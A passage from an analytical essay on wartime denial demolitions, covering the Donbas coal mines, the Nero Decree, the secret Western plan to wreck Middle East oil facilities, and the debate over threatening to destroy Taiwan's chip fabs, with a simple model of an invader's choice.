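This overstates the case, because the Germans held the eastern mines for only part of the period. If the west had produced just half of the prewar total and the east is left out, expected output is 78 million tonnes and the share denied is still 95%. Military Review's *Donbass was blown up to the Germans* gives a higher prewar figure of 94.3 million tonnes for 1940, which would raise the share denied for the whole basin to 98%. With any reasonable baseline, the share denied was far higher in the Donbas than in the Indies.

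| Case | Normal output | Output afterwards | Share denied | What the repairer had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 13.6m barrels a year | 3.7m in 1917; about 8.7m in 1918 | About 54% | German engineers and local geologists |
| Dutch East Indies | 65m barrels a year | 26m in 1942; 50m in 1943 | 36–42% | Japanese oil crews; some undamaged plant |
| Donbas | 85m tonnes a year | 1.4m to the end of 1942; 2.6m in January–August 1943 | 95–97% | 1,800 German specialists; imported and salvaged machines; hungry workers |
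| Maikop | Uncertain | About 70 barrels a day by January 1943 | Nearly all, over five months | An oil brigade of 10,794 men |
| Kuwait | 1.8m barrels a day | 0.2m in 1991; 1.1m in 1992 | About 64% | The world's specialist firms |

The Germans occupied the western Donbas for 22 months, as long as the period from March 1942 to the end of 1943 in the Indies. A short occupation therefore can't explain why those two cases differ, although it may explain most of the result at Maikop.

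A better explanation is that a coal basin depends on many things working together. Oil wells operate fairly independently, so a crew that repairs one gets oil at once if it can store or move it. A deep mine produces no coal until it has power, pumps, hoists, ventilation and miners who know the workings. Denial lasted longest where the owner had removed several of these together, the damage kept growing without maintenance, and the skilled staff had left. It was least effective where the invader arrived early, brought its own experts and could make do with part of the old output.

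### From mines to fabs

Demolishing an oilfield hardly affects the oil underground, and ordinary drilling equipment can reach it again. A fab has no equivalent resource that survives demolition. If its machines are ruined, the captor is left with the building and has to find new machines. The fairly quick recoveries in Romania and the Indies are therefore poor guides to what would happen in Taiwan.

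Germany's bombed factories seem closer to a fab, because their value also lay in their machines. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found that heavy machine tools often survived when the building around them did not. Workers could dig a lathe out of the rubble, repair it and soon use it again. Germany also had spare machine-tool capacity, since many plants ran only one shift a day. Destroying a factory building therefore removed much less capacity than it appeared to in photographs.

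A lithography machine probably would not survive such treatment. A lathe is mostly thick metal, and its operator can clean off the dust, but dust on an EUV machine's mirrors could make it useless even if the frame were undamaged. German engineers also had many possible sources for a motor or a bearing, whereas whoever captured an EUV machine could replace a Zeiss mirror only if Zeiss agreed to supply one.

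An EUV machine needs extreme stillness to print a chip, but it can evidently survive a good deal of shaking while it is switched off or stopped. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, TSMC reported that more than 70% of its tools were running again within ten hours and that its EUV machines were undamaged. The company had designed its fabs for earthquakes, and its own engineers and suppliers were there to help. Still, a hurried demolition might leave more usable equipment than its planners expected.

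Like a coal mine, a fab depends on shared services. It needs steady electricity, very pure water and filtered air, and it may deteriorate when they fail, as a mine does when its pumps stop. Nobody has published evidence on how badly an abandoned fab would deteriorate over a year. Experience in the Donbas suggests that a delay in restoring these services could do as much damage as the original demolition, especially if the captor had to rebuild a power grid first.

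The wartime comparison also applies well to the loss of skilled people. The Germans could bring coal miners from the Ruhr because Germany had a large coal industry. China has experienced chip engineers, but few or none have run EUV machines in production. If TSMC's engineers left with their process records, a captor would be worse off than the Germans were without the mine plans.

Nikopol is the main reason to doubt that a demolished fab would stay useless. A captor who held several damaged fabs could strip most of them to get one production line working. Machines of the same model would make this easier than it was for the German engineers, who moved equipment from iron mines to manganese mines. Some capacity would probably return unless the demolition ruined the same scarce parts in every fab.

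How much that matters depends on the product. Five per cent of the Donbas's coal did the Germans little good, because trains and power stations burn enormous amounts of it. Five per cent of TSMC's output of AI accelerators would be worth far more to a captor. Given TSMC's claimed 99% share of the world's supply, it would be about five times what all other manufacturers were producing.

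## Demolition plans that were refused, delayed or never used

Output statistics omit demolitions that a government ordered or planned but never carried out because people at the plant refused, stalled or withdrew. Two such cases are well documented: Hitler's March 1945 order to destroy German industry, and a secret American and British plan, begun in 1948, to wreck the Middle East's oil industry if the Soviet Union invaded. Both depended on the help of people who expected to keep earning their living from the plants.

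### Hitler's decree of March 1945

In March 1945, with Allied troops across the Rhine, Albert Speer warned Hitler in a memorandum that the German economy could hold out for only another four to eight weeks. According to the National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall*, he urged Hitler to do everything possible to help the population survive. Hitler replied that there was no need to worry about that, and on 19 March he ordered the destruction of anything in Germany that the enemy could use. *Hitler’s “Scorched Earth” Decree (Nero Decree)* (1945) made the Gauleiters, the Nazi Party's regional chiefs, responsible for destroying industrial plants, required troops to help them, and voided any order to the contrary.

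Hitler also rejected a compromise that Speer's ministry had used since the retreats of 1944, which was to "paralyse" factories rather than blow them up. Staff removed a few essential parts and hid them or took them away. Speer had argued that Germany would want the factories back once it recaptured the territory, which Hitler could hardly dispute without admitting that the war was lost. In the decree, Hitler called it a mistake to think that "only temporarily paralyzed" plants would be useful to Germany again.

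Hitler partly gave way within eleven days of issuing his demolition decree. An amending order of 30 March put Speer's ministry in charge of carrying out the decree and allowed most industrial plants to be lastingly disabled, rather than destroyed, to keep them from the enemy. The German federal archives hold this order and another of 7 April with Hitler's handwritten corrections, so the evidence for this change doesn't depend on Speer's own account.

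Much of the evidence that Speer obstructed Hitler's Nero Decree comes from Speer himself. In his memoirs, he described touring the Ruhr to persuade generals, Party chiefs and industrialists to ignore the decree, putting explosives out of reach and arming factory guards. His letter of 29 March asking Hitler to rescind the decree is in the Nuremberg trial record as one of his own defence exhibits, according to the archival note in *Hitlers „Verbrannte Erde“ Befehl (Nero-Befehl)* (1945). He was on trial for his life and had a strong reason to present himself as the man who saved German industry. He also claimed to have confessed his disobedience to Hitler at their last meeting, a story that the historian Richard J. Evans, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Nero Decree*, calls "pure invention".

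Historians generally give more of the credit to local people. A works manager who blew up his factory a few days before the Americans arrived would gain nothing, and the officials who could punish him for refusing were about to flee. The Ruhr was encircled by 1 April, so there was little time to force anyone to comply. Germany also no longer had the resources for destruction on that scale, according to WW2 Days' *Nazi Minister to Quash Hitler’s “Nero Order”*. Speer's most useful contribution may have been legal cover, because a manager with an official instruction to paralyse his plant could spare it while appearing to obey.

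The Nazi regime had wrecked the Donbas mines without much hesitation when it retreated in 1943, but those mines were other people's livelihood. The Soviet demolition of 1941 is harder to explain this way, since Soviet managers destroyed plants they had run themselves. But they faced severe punishment if they disobeyed, and many were leaving with their machines for new factories further east, while German managers in 1945 had nowhere to go. People may be much more willing to destroy a plant if they are leaving it and have work elsewhere.

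### Sweden's iron mines

McKinney and Harris (2021) say in *Broken Nest* that Sweden also tried to deter a German attack during the war, in part by threatening to selectively destroy its iron mines, an important source of ore for German industry. They cite this threat as a precedent for their proposal that Taiwan threaten to destroy its fabs. Their source is a 1960 article by Gunnar Hägglöf, a Swedish diplomat, and they present no evidence that the threat affected German decisions.

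Germany never invaded Sweden, but it had a good reason not to even without the threat to the mines. Sweden was selling it the ore, and an invasion would have disrupted the supply. The threat might have made Germany more cautious, or German planners might not have considered it. Nobody knows whether Swedish miners would have carried it out. If they had, the ore would still have been in the ground, and the experience of the Donbas and Nikopol suggests that an occupier might have needed months or years to reach it.

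### A plan to wreck the Middle East's oil industry

In 1948 the American military chiefs concluded that the Allies could not expect to hold the Middle East's oil against a determined Soviet attack. The National Security Council's *Demolition and Abandonment of Oil Facilities and Fields in the Middle East* (1948) therefore proposed destroying the industry as a last resort. With people and materials already in place, the Allies could destroy refineries, storage tanks and loading equipment in a few hours. This alone would deny the Soviets the oil, because they could not process or move it.

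The National Security Council's *Removal and Demolition of Oil Facilities, Equipment and Supplies* (1948) left plugging the wells with concrete for further study, along with the possibility of using radioactive material to keep the enemy out of the oilfields. Plugging would take another 30 to 60 days. Its main purpose was to protect the oil, because a Soviet army that later had to retreat might otherwise set the wells on fire, as the Iraqis did in Kuwait in 1991. President Truman approved a revised policy, NSC 26/2, in January 1949.

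The United States took responsibility for Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar, and Britain for Iran and Iraq. The most advanced plan was for Saudi Arabia, where Aramco, a company owned by American oil firms, held the concession. *The Top-Secret Cold War Plan to Keep Soviet Hands Off Middle Eastern Oil* (Everly, 2016) describes how the CIA organised the plan with Aramco's help. The company earmarked 645 employees, of whom 45 knew the whole plan and most of the others knew only their own tasks. Five CIA agents worked undercover in the company to report on the plan's progress.

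In early 1952 Aramco told a visiting American mission that it could carry out the demolitions in 48 hours, including 24 hours to brief the staff. Bahrain's oil company needed 100 men and one to two days, and its instructions were detailed enough for people without technical knowledge. The National Security Council's *Sixth Progress Report on NSC 26 Series* (1953) gives these figures and claims that prewar plans for denying oil facilities had "never before been so perfected".

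The Americans chose targets whose loss would leave a plant unusable for 6 to 12 months but let its owners restart it fairly quickly after a liberation. The British planned to destroy refineries, power houses and pumping stations completely, because they assumed the Soviets would destroy anything left intact before leaving. They also saw little point in plugging Iraq's wells, because the Soviets could bring rigs from Iran and drill new wells, much as German engineers had done in Romania.

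### The companies back out

The plan depended on the oil companies, which had the staff and knew which equipment was hardest to replace. But they worked under concessions that the host governments could cancel. Sir William Fraser, chairman of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, learned in late 1950 that the plan would use hundreds of his employees, and withdrew the company from it. Under government pressure he later relented, on condition that carrying out the plan would need his approval until he was sure the company would recover its losses. A few weeks later Iran nationalised the company.

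The other companies had agreed to help, but by January 1953 none of the four in the American area would accept responsibility for the demolitions. They feared for their concessions and doubted that they could order employees to do such work under existing contracts. Officials planned instead to ask individual employees to volunteer once the invasion had begun. The State Department admitted that volunteers might be less effective than a trained organisation, and finding them would now use up some of the 48 hours.

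British and American officials discussed a set of letters to reassure the companies. One would requisition their property "for destruction", another would state that the employees were acting as individuals on government orders, and a third would promise to seek the local ruler's approval. The letters would have given the companies cover similar to what the paralysis order gave German managers. But Everly found that both governments refused when companies asked for such letters in advance. The British suspected that the companies wanted to use them to claim compensation.

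Aramco was producing more than twice as much oil as in 1948, so it had more to lose if the Saudis found out. In March 1952 it said it would stop planning the demolition of its surface plant unless the Saudi government knew about the plan. In July it asked the Americans to take their explosives away. The Americans left them in place because moving them seemed more likely to give the secret away.

The plans soon went out of date because staff stopped updating them and practising for them while the oil industry kept growing. The American consul general had judged the Saudi plans adequate in February 1952. Eighteen months later, the National Security Council's *Seventh Progress Report on NSC 26 Series* (1953) warned that nobody could assume the plans were still current or that enough trained technicians were still available.

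### The cost of secrecy

The Americans knew they had no legal right to enter a friendly country in peacetime and destroy its resources without its consent, but they chose not to ask for it. They were about to invite the region's governments into a defensive alliance and did not want to reveal that they were also planning for the loss of those governments' territory. They refused Aramco's request to tell the Saudis and Kuwait Oil's request to tell Kuwait. Even the king who came to the Saudi throne in 1953 may never have known about the plans, according to Unredacted's *Britain Considered Nuking Middle East Oil Fields if USSR Invaded* (2016).

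George Prussing, the CIA officer who worked with the companies, told British oil executives that secrecy mattered more than the success of any operation. This priority weakened the plans. Plugging wells required large, trained crews and equipment placed at the wells beforehand, and British planners concluded that Iraqi employees would notice such preparations. Secrecy also ruled out using the plans to deter the Soviet Union.

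During the Second World War, troops and oil company staff in Iraq kept their demolition plan from the Iraqi government. They completed some demolitions in advance but put off others until enemy forces were close. By then it was too late, because the Iraqi authorities were guarding the installations and watching British staff. A government that has not agreed to the destruction of its main industry may use its police and soldiers to prevent it before the invader arrives.

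The plan stayed secret after the danger had passed. The Truman Library accidentally declassified it in 1985, but the National Security Council classified it again, according to The Kansas City Star's *Truman OK'd sabotage plot*.

### Who could give the order

Companies that needed 48 hours to destroy their plants could not wait long for permission. Under a 1951 agreement, the government whose citizens had the largest financial stake in a company would give the order after consulting the other government. For Bahrain, the American secretary of state would send his decision to the consul general in Dhahran, on the Saudi coast, who would pass it to a British official in the Gulf. In September 1952 American and British officials recommended that each government seek the other's agreement instead of only consulting it, although they also wanted a simpler procedure.

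The British wanted to let a commander in the region decide once the two governments had conferred. The Americans doubted that they should delegate the decision. A commander might act too early, but waiting for ministers in two capitals might mean acting too late, and nobody resolved this conflict. The British warned that in Iraq the enemy might advance too quickly for any consultation.

American officials also disagreed about who should carry out the plan. The State Department ran it but wanted to hand much of it to the Defense Department, because it would take effect only in a war. In April 1953 the military chiefs replied that company staff should still carry out the demolitions and that the existing arrangements could be made to work. By then Aramco had stopped cooperating in Saudi Arabia.

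### Bombs instead of engineers

Iran was the largest gap in the plans. Anglo-Iranian had produced half of the Middle East's oil, and its refinery at Abadan was the biggest in the world. Everly writes that Abadan alone could probably have fuelled a Soviet invasion. Even perfect demolitions in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Bahrain might have made little difference if the Soviets had captured Abadan intact.

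After the nationalisation, British planners judged a demolition on the ground too dangerous without refinery workers who knew the plant, and they had no troops to spare. They turned to air attack, which they expected to kill many people. They also had to consider that Iran might be neutral when the attack took place. Britain asked the United States to accept joint responsibility for the consequences, but the Americans thought a formal agreement unnecessary.

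Without Anglo-Iranian's refinery workers to help with the planned demolition on the ground, the British also considered nuclear weapons, which would have killed people far beyond the refinery. A study for the Chiefs of Staff, quoted in The National Interest's *America and Britain Once Planned to Nuke the Middle East’s Oil Fields*, called nuclear bombardment "the most complete method of destroying oil installations". By 1956 Britain's Chiefs of Staff Committee thought growing American influence in Iran was making demolition on the ground more likely to be possible.

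### Why the plans lapsed

By the end of 1953 the United States could no longer make denial plans inside Saudi Arabia, because Aramco would not cooperate without Saudi consent. The National Security Council's *Denial and Conservation of Middle East Oil in Event of War* (1953) also said that the Soviets were unlikely to be able to use the oil outside the region, so it had become more important to preserve it for the West and to keep Soviet forces from using it locally.

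Meanwhile, the West had come to depend more on the oil. The United States was importing about 600,000 barrels a day more than it exported, roughly double the 1949 figure. A policy approved in 1954 put more emphasis on plugging wells and made air strikes the last resort. Three years later, the National Security Council's *Protection and Conservation of Middle East Oil Resources and Facilities* (1957) dropped demolition by civilians as impracticable and assigned it to the armed forces. IranWire reports that the last known reference to the denial plans dates from the Kennedy administration.

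The Soviets never invaded, so nobody knows what the companies would have done. They would probably have been less reluctant than they were in peacetime, because a concession would have been worth little with Soviet tanks approaching. Many employees might also have volunteered. Dutch oil company staff wrecked their own installations in 1942, but at Palembang they ran out of time. Volunteers in Saudi Arabia, with old plans and no practice, might also have run out of time.

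### Measures that the owner can undo

The people who had to carry out these plans objected least to measures that spared the plant. German managers could accept hiding a few parts. Aramco kept planning to plug wells after it dropped its plans to destroy its surface plant, because it could explain plugging to the Saudis as a way to protect their oil.

A disabling measure that the owner can undo denies the plant to a captor only while the owner refuses to help. A German manager who had hidden his factory's motors could bring them out again when the Allies wanted production to resume, and he usually had good reason to. Disabling plants this way would have worked better against an occupier whom the managers hated, if they could resist threats.

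The American demolition plan avoided this weakness by targeting parts that the Soviets would struggle to replace but Aramco could order from its usual suppliers. It would have worked only if the Soviets could not capture those suppliers, find substitutes or strip parts from another refinery. The estimate of 6 to 12 months was never tested. EUV machines would suit such a plan unusually well, because an invader of Taiwan would not control ASML, their only maker. A fab's managers would give up much less by removing a few parts that only ASML or Zeiss could replace than by demolishing the fab, although someone would still have to remove the same parts from every machine and get them out of the invader's reach.

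## The argument over destroying Taiwan's chip plants

Public debate about denying China Taiwan's fabs has mostly been about destroying them permanently, although removing a few irreplaceable parts might be easier. The debate took off in November 2021, when Jared McKinney and Peter Harris published their "broken nest" proposal in a US Army War College journal, arguing that Taiwan should threaten to destroy its own chip industry if China invaded. The article became the college's most downloaded paper of the year, according to the trade news site Data Center Dynamics.

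The name comes from a Chinese proverb meaning that no egg stays whole under a broken nest. McKinney has since named another inspiration, a Chinese series of science fiction novels in which humans try to deter alien invaders by threatening to reveal where both species live, which would get both destroyed. Carrying out Taiwan's threat would also badly hurt both Taiwan and its attacker.

### The proposal step by step

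For decades the United States discouraged an invasion of Taiwan by making it look likely to fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. President Truman put the Seventh Fleet between Taiwan and the mainland in 1950, and President Clinton sent two carrier groups to the region in the 1990s. McKinney and Harris think this deterrent is weakening, because China could probably overrun Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with navy connections told them that China's military aims to succeed within 14 hours and expects the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond.

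One unnamed analyst is weak evidence, especially when the analyst's country would like to seem unstoppable. Roger Cliff of the Army War College said on a podcast discussing McKinney and Harris's article that he had concluded in 2015 that China could not conquer Taiwan in the near term. He thinks the United States can keep it that way without an all-out arms race. McKinney later said in ChinaTalk's *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion (Pt. II)* that an invasion would be "incredibly hard". If they are right, Taiwan needs the threat to destroy its fabs less urgently, but the threat could still help.

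Washington could instead threaten a much wider war. McKinney and Harris reject this because such a war would be ruinous for the United States too, so China might not believe the threat. They prefer deterrence by punishment that does not depend on American force, under which China might take Taiwan but would lose more than it gained.

McKinney and Harris's package has four main parts. Taiwan would buy weapons that increase an invader's losses in a landing, prepare its people for a long resistance and threaten to destroy TSMC's plants, while neighbouring countries would threaten to rearm. They also propose sanctions, Taiwanese missile strikes on chip plants in mainland China and possibly American consent to nuclear weapons for Japan, South Korea and Australia. They say none of these punishments would be enough alone. In a debate about their article, McKinney complained that everyone focused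 on the economic part as if it were the only one.

The threat to destroy the fabs depends on China's need for Taiwanese chips. Chinese plants made only 6% of the chips used in China in 2020, so McKinney and Harris expected the loss of TSMC to cripple the country's high-tech industries during a war. They did not claim that China wants Taiwan for its fabs, and Harris has said critics often misread them on this point.

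To convince Beijing, McKinney and Harris suggest an automatic mechanism that would destroy the plants once someone confirmed an invasion. They don't explain how it would work or who would confirm the invasion.

The United States and its allies would also plan to evacuate Taiwan's chip engineers and give them refuge. In an interview about McKinney and Harris's article, McKinney said that people can rebuild the plants in time, but only with skilled staff. Evacuation would therefore make the damage last longer. But if China really could succeed in 14 hours, there would be almost no time to fly out thousands of engineers and their families. The evacuation would have to begin on a warning of invasion, and it would disrupt the fabs even if the warning was false.

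The last step is to make peace more acceptable to Beijing. McKinney and Harris think that China's "cost of restraint", meaning what it loses by not attacking, is rising as Taiwan's people feel less Chinese. They want Washington to state plainly that it has no plans to support independence. Cliff replies that this is already American policy, and Doshi (2025) told a Senate committee that American statements aim to reassure China on this point. Eric Chan, a US Air Force strategist, doubts that the cost of restraint is rising, because polls show that most Taiwanese want to keep the island's present ambiguous status.

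### A model of the invader's choice

A simple formula makes it easier to see where the two sides disagree. The invader's expected gain from a successful war is

V + pF − C

where V is the value of the island, F is the value of working fabs, p is the chance that the fabs survive in usable condition, and C is the cost of the war. If the invader loses nothing by waiting, it attacks when the result is above zero. A threat to destroy the fabs works by lowering p.

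The numbers below are invented. In each case the threat lowers p from 0.9 to 0.1.

| Case | V | F | C | Gain at p = 0.9 | Gain at p = 0.1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close decision | 60 | 30 | 75 | +12 | −12 | The threat prevents the invasion |
| Island worth the war by itself | 100 | 30 | 75 | +52 | +28 | China invades either way |
| War too costly even for island and fabs | 40 | 30 | 75 | −8 | −32 | China stays out either way |

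Even reducing p to zero can change the decision only if the war costs more than the island is worth but less than the island and the fabs are worth together. This will seldom be true if F is small compared with V and C.

Beijing may also lose by waiting. Suppose that in the close case it expects to lose 20 by leaving Taiwan alone. It would then invade even if it were certain that the fabs would be destroyed, because it would lose only 15. If American reassurance reduced the expected loss from waiting to 10, the threat would work again, because invading at p = 0.1 would lose Beijing 12. This is why McKinney and Harris pair the threat with reassurance.

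The formula assumes that the invasion succeeds. If it might fail, the invader has to multiply V + pF by its chance of success, but C stays the same. In the second case, where destroying the fabs made no difference, China would stay out if its chance of success fell below about 59%, even with p at 0.9. Cliff seems right to want the United States to concentrate on its ability to defeat an invasion, because military defence puts at risk everything the invader hopes to gain, not only the fabs that demolition would affect.

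McKinney and Harris would object that F leaves out part of the punishment. China buys chips from Taiwan and would lose them if the fabs were destroyed. If that loss is worth 20, China loses 50 rather than 30 when the fabs are destroyed, and the threat matters in more cases. But a war would probably end this trade even if every fab survived. C would then already include the loss, and the threat would not add to it.

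### Whether Beijing cares enough about chips

David Sacks argues against the proposal in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*. He says that China wanted Taiwan before semiconductors existed and would want it just as much if it were a poor farming society. He adds that a Chinese government that chose war would already have accepted the economic consequences. In the model's terms, he thinks V is so large that nothing done to the fabs could change China's decision.

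Beijing has taken a similar position. According to McKinney, the website of its Taiwan Affairs Office carried a full-page rebuttal, and the Chinese government led the way in arguing that unification has nothing to do with TSMC. It would have reason to say so even if it privately worried about the fabs, because admitting this would encourage Taiwan to make the threat.

McKinney answers that a long-standing wish for Taiwan can't explain why China hasn't invaded in 75 years. On this account, China has waited because it expected an invasion to do it more harm than good, and the fabs are now part of that calculation. This is a good reply to the claim that chips can't matter, but it doesn't show that they matter enough to determine whether China invades.

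Harris has some evidence that influential Chinese people see the fabs as a prize. Chen Wenling, an economist who once worked for China's State Council, called in June 2022 for seizing TSMC to secure the country's industry. The columnist Chen Feng described Taiwan's chip industry as a possible springboard for China's economy. Harris adds that, according to The New York Times, American intelligence officials believe Xi Jinping worries about access to Taiwanese chips. None of this shows how Xi would weigh the fabs against unification, and neither the economist nor the columnist makes decisions about war.

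Chan thinks the proposal might have deterred an earlier generation of Chinese leaders but not Xi, who has repeatedly accepted economic harm for political ends. In his debate with McKinney and Harris, he cited the crackdowns on Hong Kong, technology companies and private education. He also said that Chinese leaders worry much more about supplies of food and fuel in a long war than about chips. McKinney replied that no modern state can do without chips, and that China accounted for a third of world demand while Chinese suppliers met only about 10% of China's demand. Both could be right, because a chip shortage would reduce China's output, but its leaders could still worry more about a food shortage that could lose it the war.

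Cliff is persuaded by a further point in Chan's written reply in the same army journal, that any war over Taiwan would do China enormous economic damage anyway. Cliff notes that China sells more than $600 billion of goods a year to the United States and Japan alone, nearly 5% of its economy, and would probably lose that trade. He considers destroying the chip plants a fairly minor extra cost by comparison, but still thinks the proposal has some merit because any added cost helps a little.

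Cliff's more basic objection is to treating China as a single rational decision-maker. He argues that the leaders care most about keeping power, and that whoever brought Taiwan under Beijing's rule would be remembered as a national hero. China already trades and travels freely with the island, so most of what it would gain is symbolic. Outsiders can't reliably estimate V, so they can't tell which row of the table applies.

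Patrick Mendis and Hon-Min Yau also doubt the economic reasoning in *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, published in The National Interest. They point out that threats of sanctions did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and that China used force in the crises of 1954–55 and 1958 even though Taiwan had no chip industry. The Russian example is stronger, because in the 1950s China attacked small islands near its coast and did not try to land on Taiwan itself.

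Export controls are changing China's stake in the fabs. McKinney argued in 2024 that the controls weaken the threat to cut off China's chip supply, because in a war China wouldn't miss chips it already couldn't buy. But if China fails to make advanced chips at home, capturing TSMC could look like the only way to catch up. The controls would then make working fabs a more valuable prize and give Taiwan more reason to threaten to destroy them. *Deterrence Gap* (McKinney and Harris, 2024) lists China's separation from the world's chip supply among four reasons why an invasion has become more likely. It puts the chance of an invasion within ten years towards the upper end of a range from 51% to 80%, but acknowledges that only 10% of specialists in a recent survey considered an invasion likely.

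### What losing the fabs would cost

Michèle Flournoy, a former American under secretary of defence, objected at a 2023 conference that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy two trillion dollars in the first year and halt manufacturing worldwide. McKinney, who quotes her in order to disagree, does not say how she arrived at the figure. The world does depend heavily on Taiwan for chips. Sacks reports that Taiwanese companies hold 68% of the world chip market and that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. In 2024 Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, told Congress that the United States bought 92% of its leading-edge chips from TSMC in Taiwan, and that a Chinese seizure of the company would be "absolutely devastating".

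McKinney finds Flournoy's argument strange, because a Chinese invasion would already have caused huge damage and he thinks she implies that the United States should go on buying advanced chips from occupied Taiwan. A stronger version of her objection is that destroying the fabs removes any chance of restarting them after a Chinese retreat, a ceasefire or a negotiated settlement. Anyone deciding to destroy them would need to be very sure that Taiwan was lost.

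Neither separates the cost of demolition from the cost of the war. If fighting or a blockade stopped Taiwan's exports for a year, the world would lose that year's chips even if the fabs survived. Demolition would add only the later losses. Suppose, for illustration, that captured fabs could export again after two years and that building replacements elsewhere took five. Demolition would then add three years of shortage. At Flournoy's rate, those years would cost $6 trillion, although the yearly loss would presumably shrink as other chipmakers expanded.

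The same comparison shows how much demolition would deny China. If nobody could run the captured fabs, destroying them would take little from China or the rest of the world. If China could soon restart them, demolition would deprive it of a major asset and everyone else of chips it might have sold them. Someone who thinks the fabs would be useless to China therefore can't also blame their demolition for a long world shortage.

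### Whether an embargo would be enough

Sacks considers demolition unnecessary because the United States could make the fabs useless without force. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make machines that deposit materials on wafers or find tiny defects in them, and nobody can make advanced chips without such machines. The US government could forbid these companies to support a captured fab, a form of service denial. Sacks expects that the fabs would then be unable even to maintain their existing equipment.

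If Sacks is right, the embargo has already made p small and the threat of demolition adds little. Lowering p from 0.2 to 0.1 in the model reduces China's expected gain by only 3. However, deterrence depends on Beijing's own estimate of p. McKinney thinks public assurances that China could never run the fabs "functioned almost as invitations" to take them. If Beijing shares McKinney's confidence that Chinese engineers would eventually manage to run them, an embargo will deter it much less than Sacks expects.

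Sacks also argues that talk of destroying the fabs does harm in peacetime. In February 2023 Chinese state media began discussing an alleged American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan", and the foreign minister, Qin Gang, repeated the phrase the next month. Sacks fears that such talk will make the Taiwanese trust Washington less and see less point in resisting an invader. McKinney replies that Chinese propaganda nearly always left out that the fabs would be destroyed only after an invasion. But a threat has to be public to deter anyone, and Taiwan can't control how Beijing describes it.

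No one has measured the effect on Taiwanese morale. In the model's close case, the threat turns a Chinese gain of 12 into a loss of 12. If the quarrel over the fabs weakened Taiwan's will to fight enough to lower C by more than 12, China would invade despite the threat.

### Who would decide

McKinney and Harris wanted Taiwan to make the threat and the United States to support it. Several Americans have since suggested that the United States might have to destroy the fabs itself. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, compared this with Britain's attack on the French fleet in July 1940, after France had surrendered to Germany. Britain could not be sure that the French would keep their ships out of German hands, and it would not take the risk. The attack killed more than a thousand French sailors.

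The comparison is fair in that an ally's property can become a danger to everyone else once the ally has lost. But German crews could have used captured warships fairly soon, whereas a captured fab would need foreign parts and supplies. The French also kept their word, sinking the rest of the fleet themselves when German troops tried to seize it at Toulon in November 1942. And Britain was trying to limit its losses, not to deter Germany from invading France, so the attack is little evidence of whether a threat of destruction can prevent a war.

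In 2023 Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, made remarks that many people took as a call for the United States to blow up TSMC's plants if China invaded. The idea was that China would have less reason to attack if it knew this in advance. Moulton later said people had clipped his comments selectively. Brian Hioe, writing in the Taiwanese magazine New Bloom, reports that media sympathetic to Taiwan's opposition camp seized on the remarks as proof that America was unreliable. Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said his forces would not allow the United States to destroy TSMC. According to Hioe, an American attack on the plants would be an act of war, which Taiwan's military would resist. Chiu had also denied that the government would evacuate TSMC's engineers first in an invasion.

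Chiu had reason to object beyond national pride, because a minister who agreed that an ally might bomb the country's most valuable factories would seem to accept defeat in advance. His answer doesn't show what the military would do if Chinese troops had already reached a fab, when it might have little power to stop anyone.

Before he took office, Elbridge Colby argued on social media that the United States should have a say in whether Taiwan's fabs are destroyed. He wrote in 2023 that letting China have TSMC untouched would be "insane", and that destroying it was "not just a Taiwanese decision". If China gained the fabs, other countries would face a stronger Chinese military and might lose their chip supply. According to Asia Business Daily's *'TSMC Chotohwa Strategy' Growing Geopolitical Risks Amid US-China Conflict*, he also argued that if Taiwan were unwilling to threaten its own fabs,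 it would appear to lack resolve and make an invasion more likely.

Colby became the Pentagon's policy chief in 2025, which alarmed people in Taiwan, according to Hioe (2025). He does not seem to have repeated the idea publicly since then. At his confirmation hearing he called Taiwan "very important" but not an "existential" interest of the United States (Brookings, 2026). In March 2026 he described large arms sales to Taiwan as an important part of the administration's policy (Taipei Times, 2026). That month he also presented the new defence strategy to senators as a way to advance Americans' concrete interests (Colby, 2026). In August, when a reporter asked about Taiwan's annual military exercise, he urged Asian countries to seek "peace through strength" (TaiwanPlus, *Top Pentagon Advisor Backs Stronger Deterrence To Maintain Peace in Asia*).

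His silence about the fabs may mean he has changed his mind, or only that officials have to be more careful than commentators. Meanwhile, Washington's public chip policy towards Taiwan has been cooperative. The two governments issued a joint statement on economic security in January 2026, which the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* presents as part of a deeper partnership in AI chips.

American bombing would also contradict the original proposal. McKinney and Harris say their strategy depends on the United States doing nothing that Chinese leaders would consider an act of war. Bombing fabs that Chinese troops had just occupied would clearly be one. A government that wasn't willing to fight for Taiwan would have to risk war with China to destroy Taiwan's factories.

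### Why the threat is hard to believe

The threat to destroy the fabs is meant to prevent an invasion. Once an invasion has begun, the threat has failed, and carrying it out can't undo what China has already spent or bring back the dead. It would also deprive Taiwan's people of their most important industry just as they came under occupation. The defender would then have strong reasons not to destroy the fabs, and Beijing can foresee this.

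Mendis and Yau argue that deterrence normally means threatening the enemy's assets, whereas Taiwan would be threatening its own. They doubt that demolition could stop an invasion already under way, and they warn that it would deprive Taiwan of the chips it needs for missiles. How much that loss would matter depends on how long the war lasts, since missile makers could work from stocks for a time. The fabs would also stop making chips anyway if the fighting cut off their power or imported supplies.

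Taiwan could still have reasons to destroy the plants. Its leaders might want to keep them out of a hostile army's hands or show allies that they were still fighting, and some might act out of anger. But China could offer to spare the plants and keep the staff employed in return for a quick surrender. A government that had already lost the war might accept, and so might the engineers. German managers in 1945 and Aramco in the 1950s both tried to avoid wrecking plants they expected to keep earning money from.

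Beijing does not have to be certain that Taiwan would destroy its fabs to be deterred. In the close case above, China stays out once p falls below one half. If the fabs have a 90% chance of surviving when Taiwan spares them and no chance when Taiwan tries to destroy them, Beijing would stay out only if it thought deliberate destruction was at least 44% likely. If it put the likelihood at 20%, p would fall only to 0.72 and invading would still look worthwhile.

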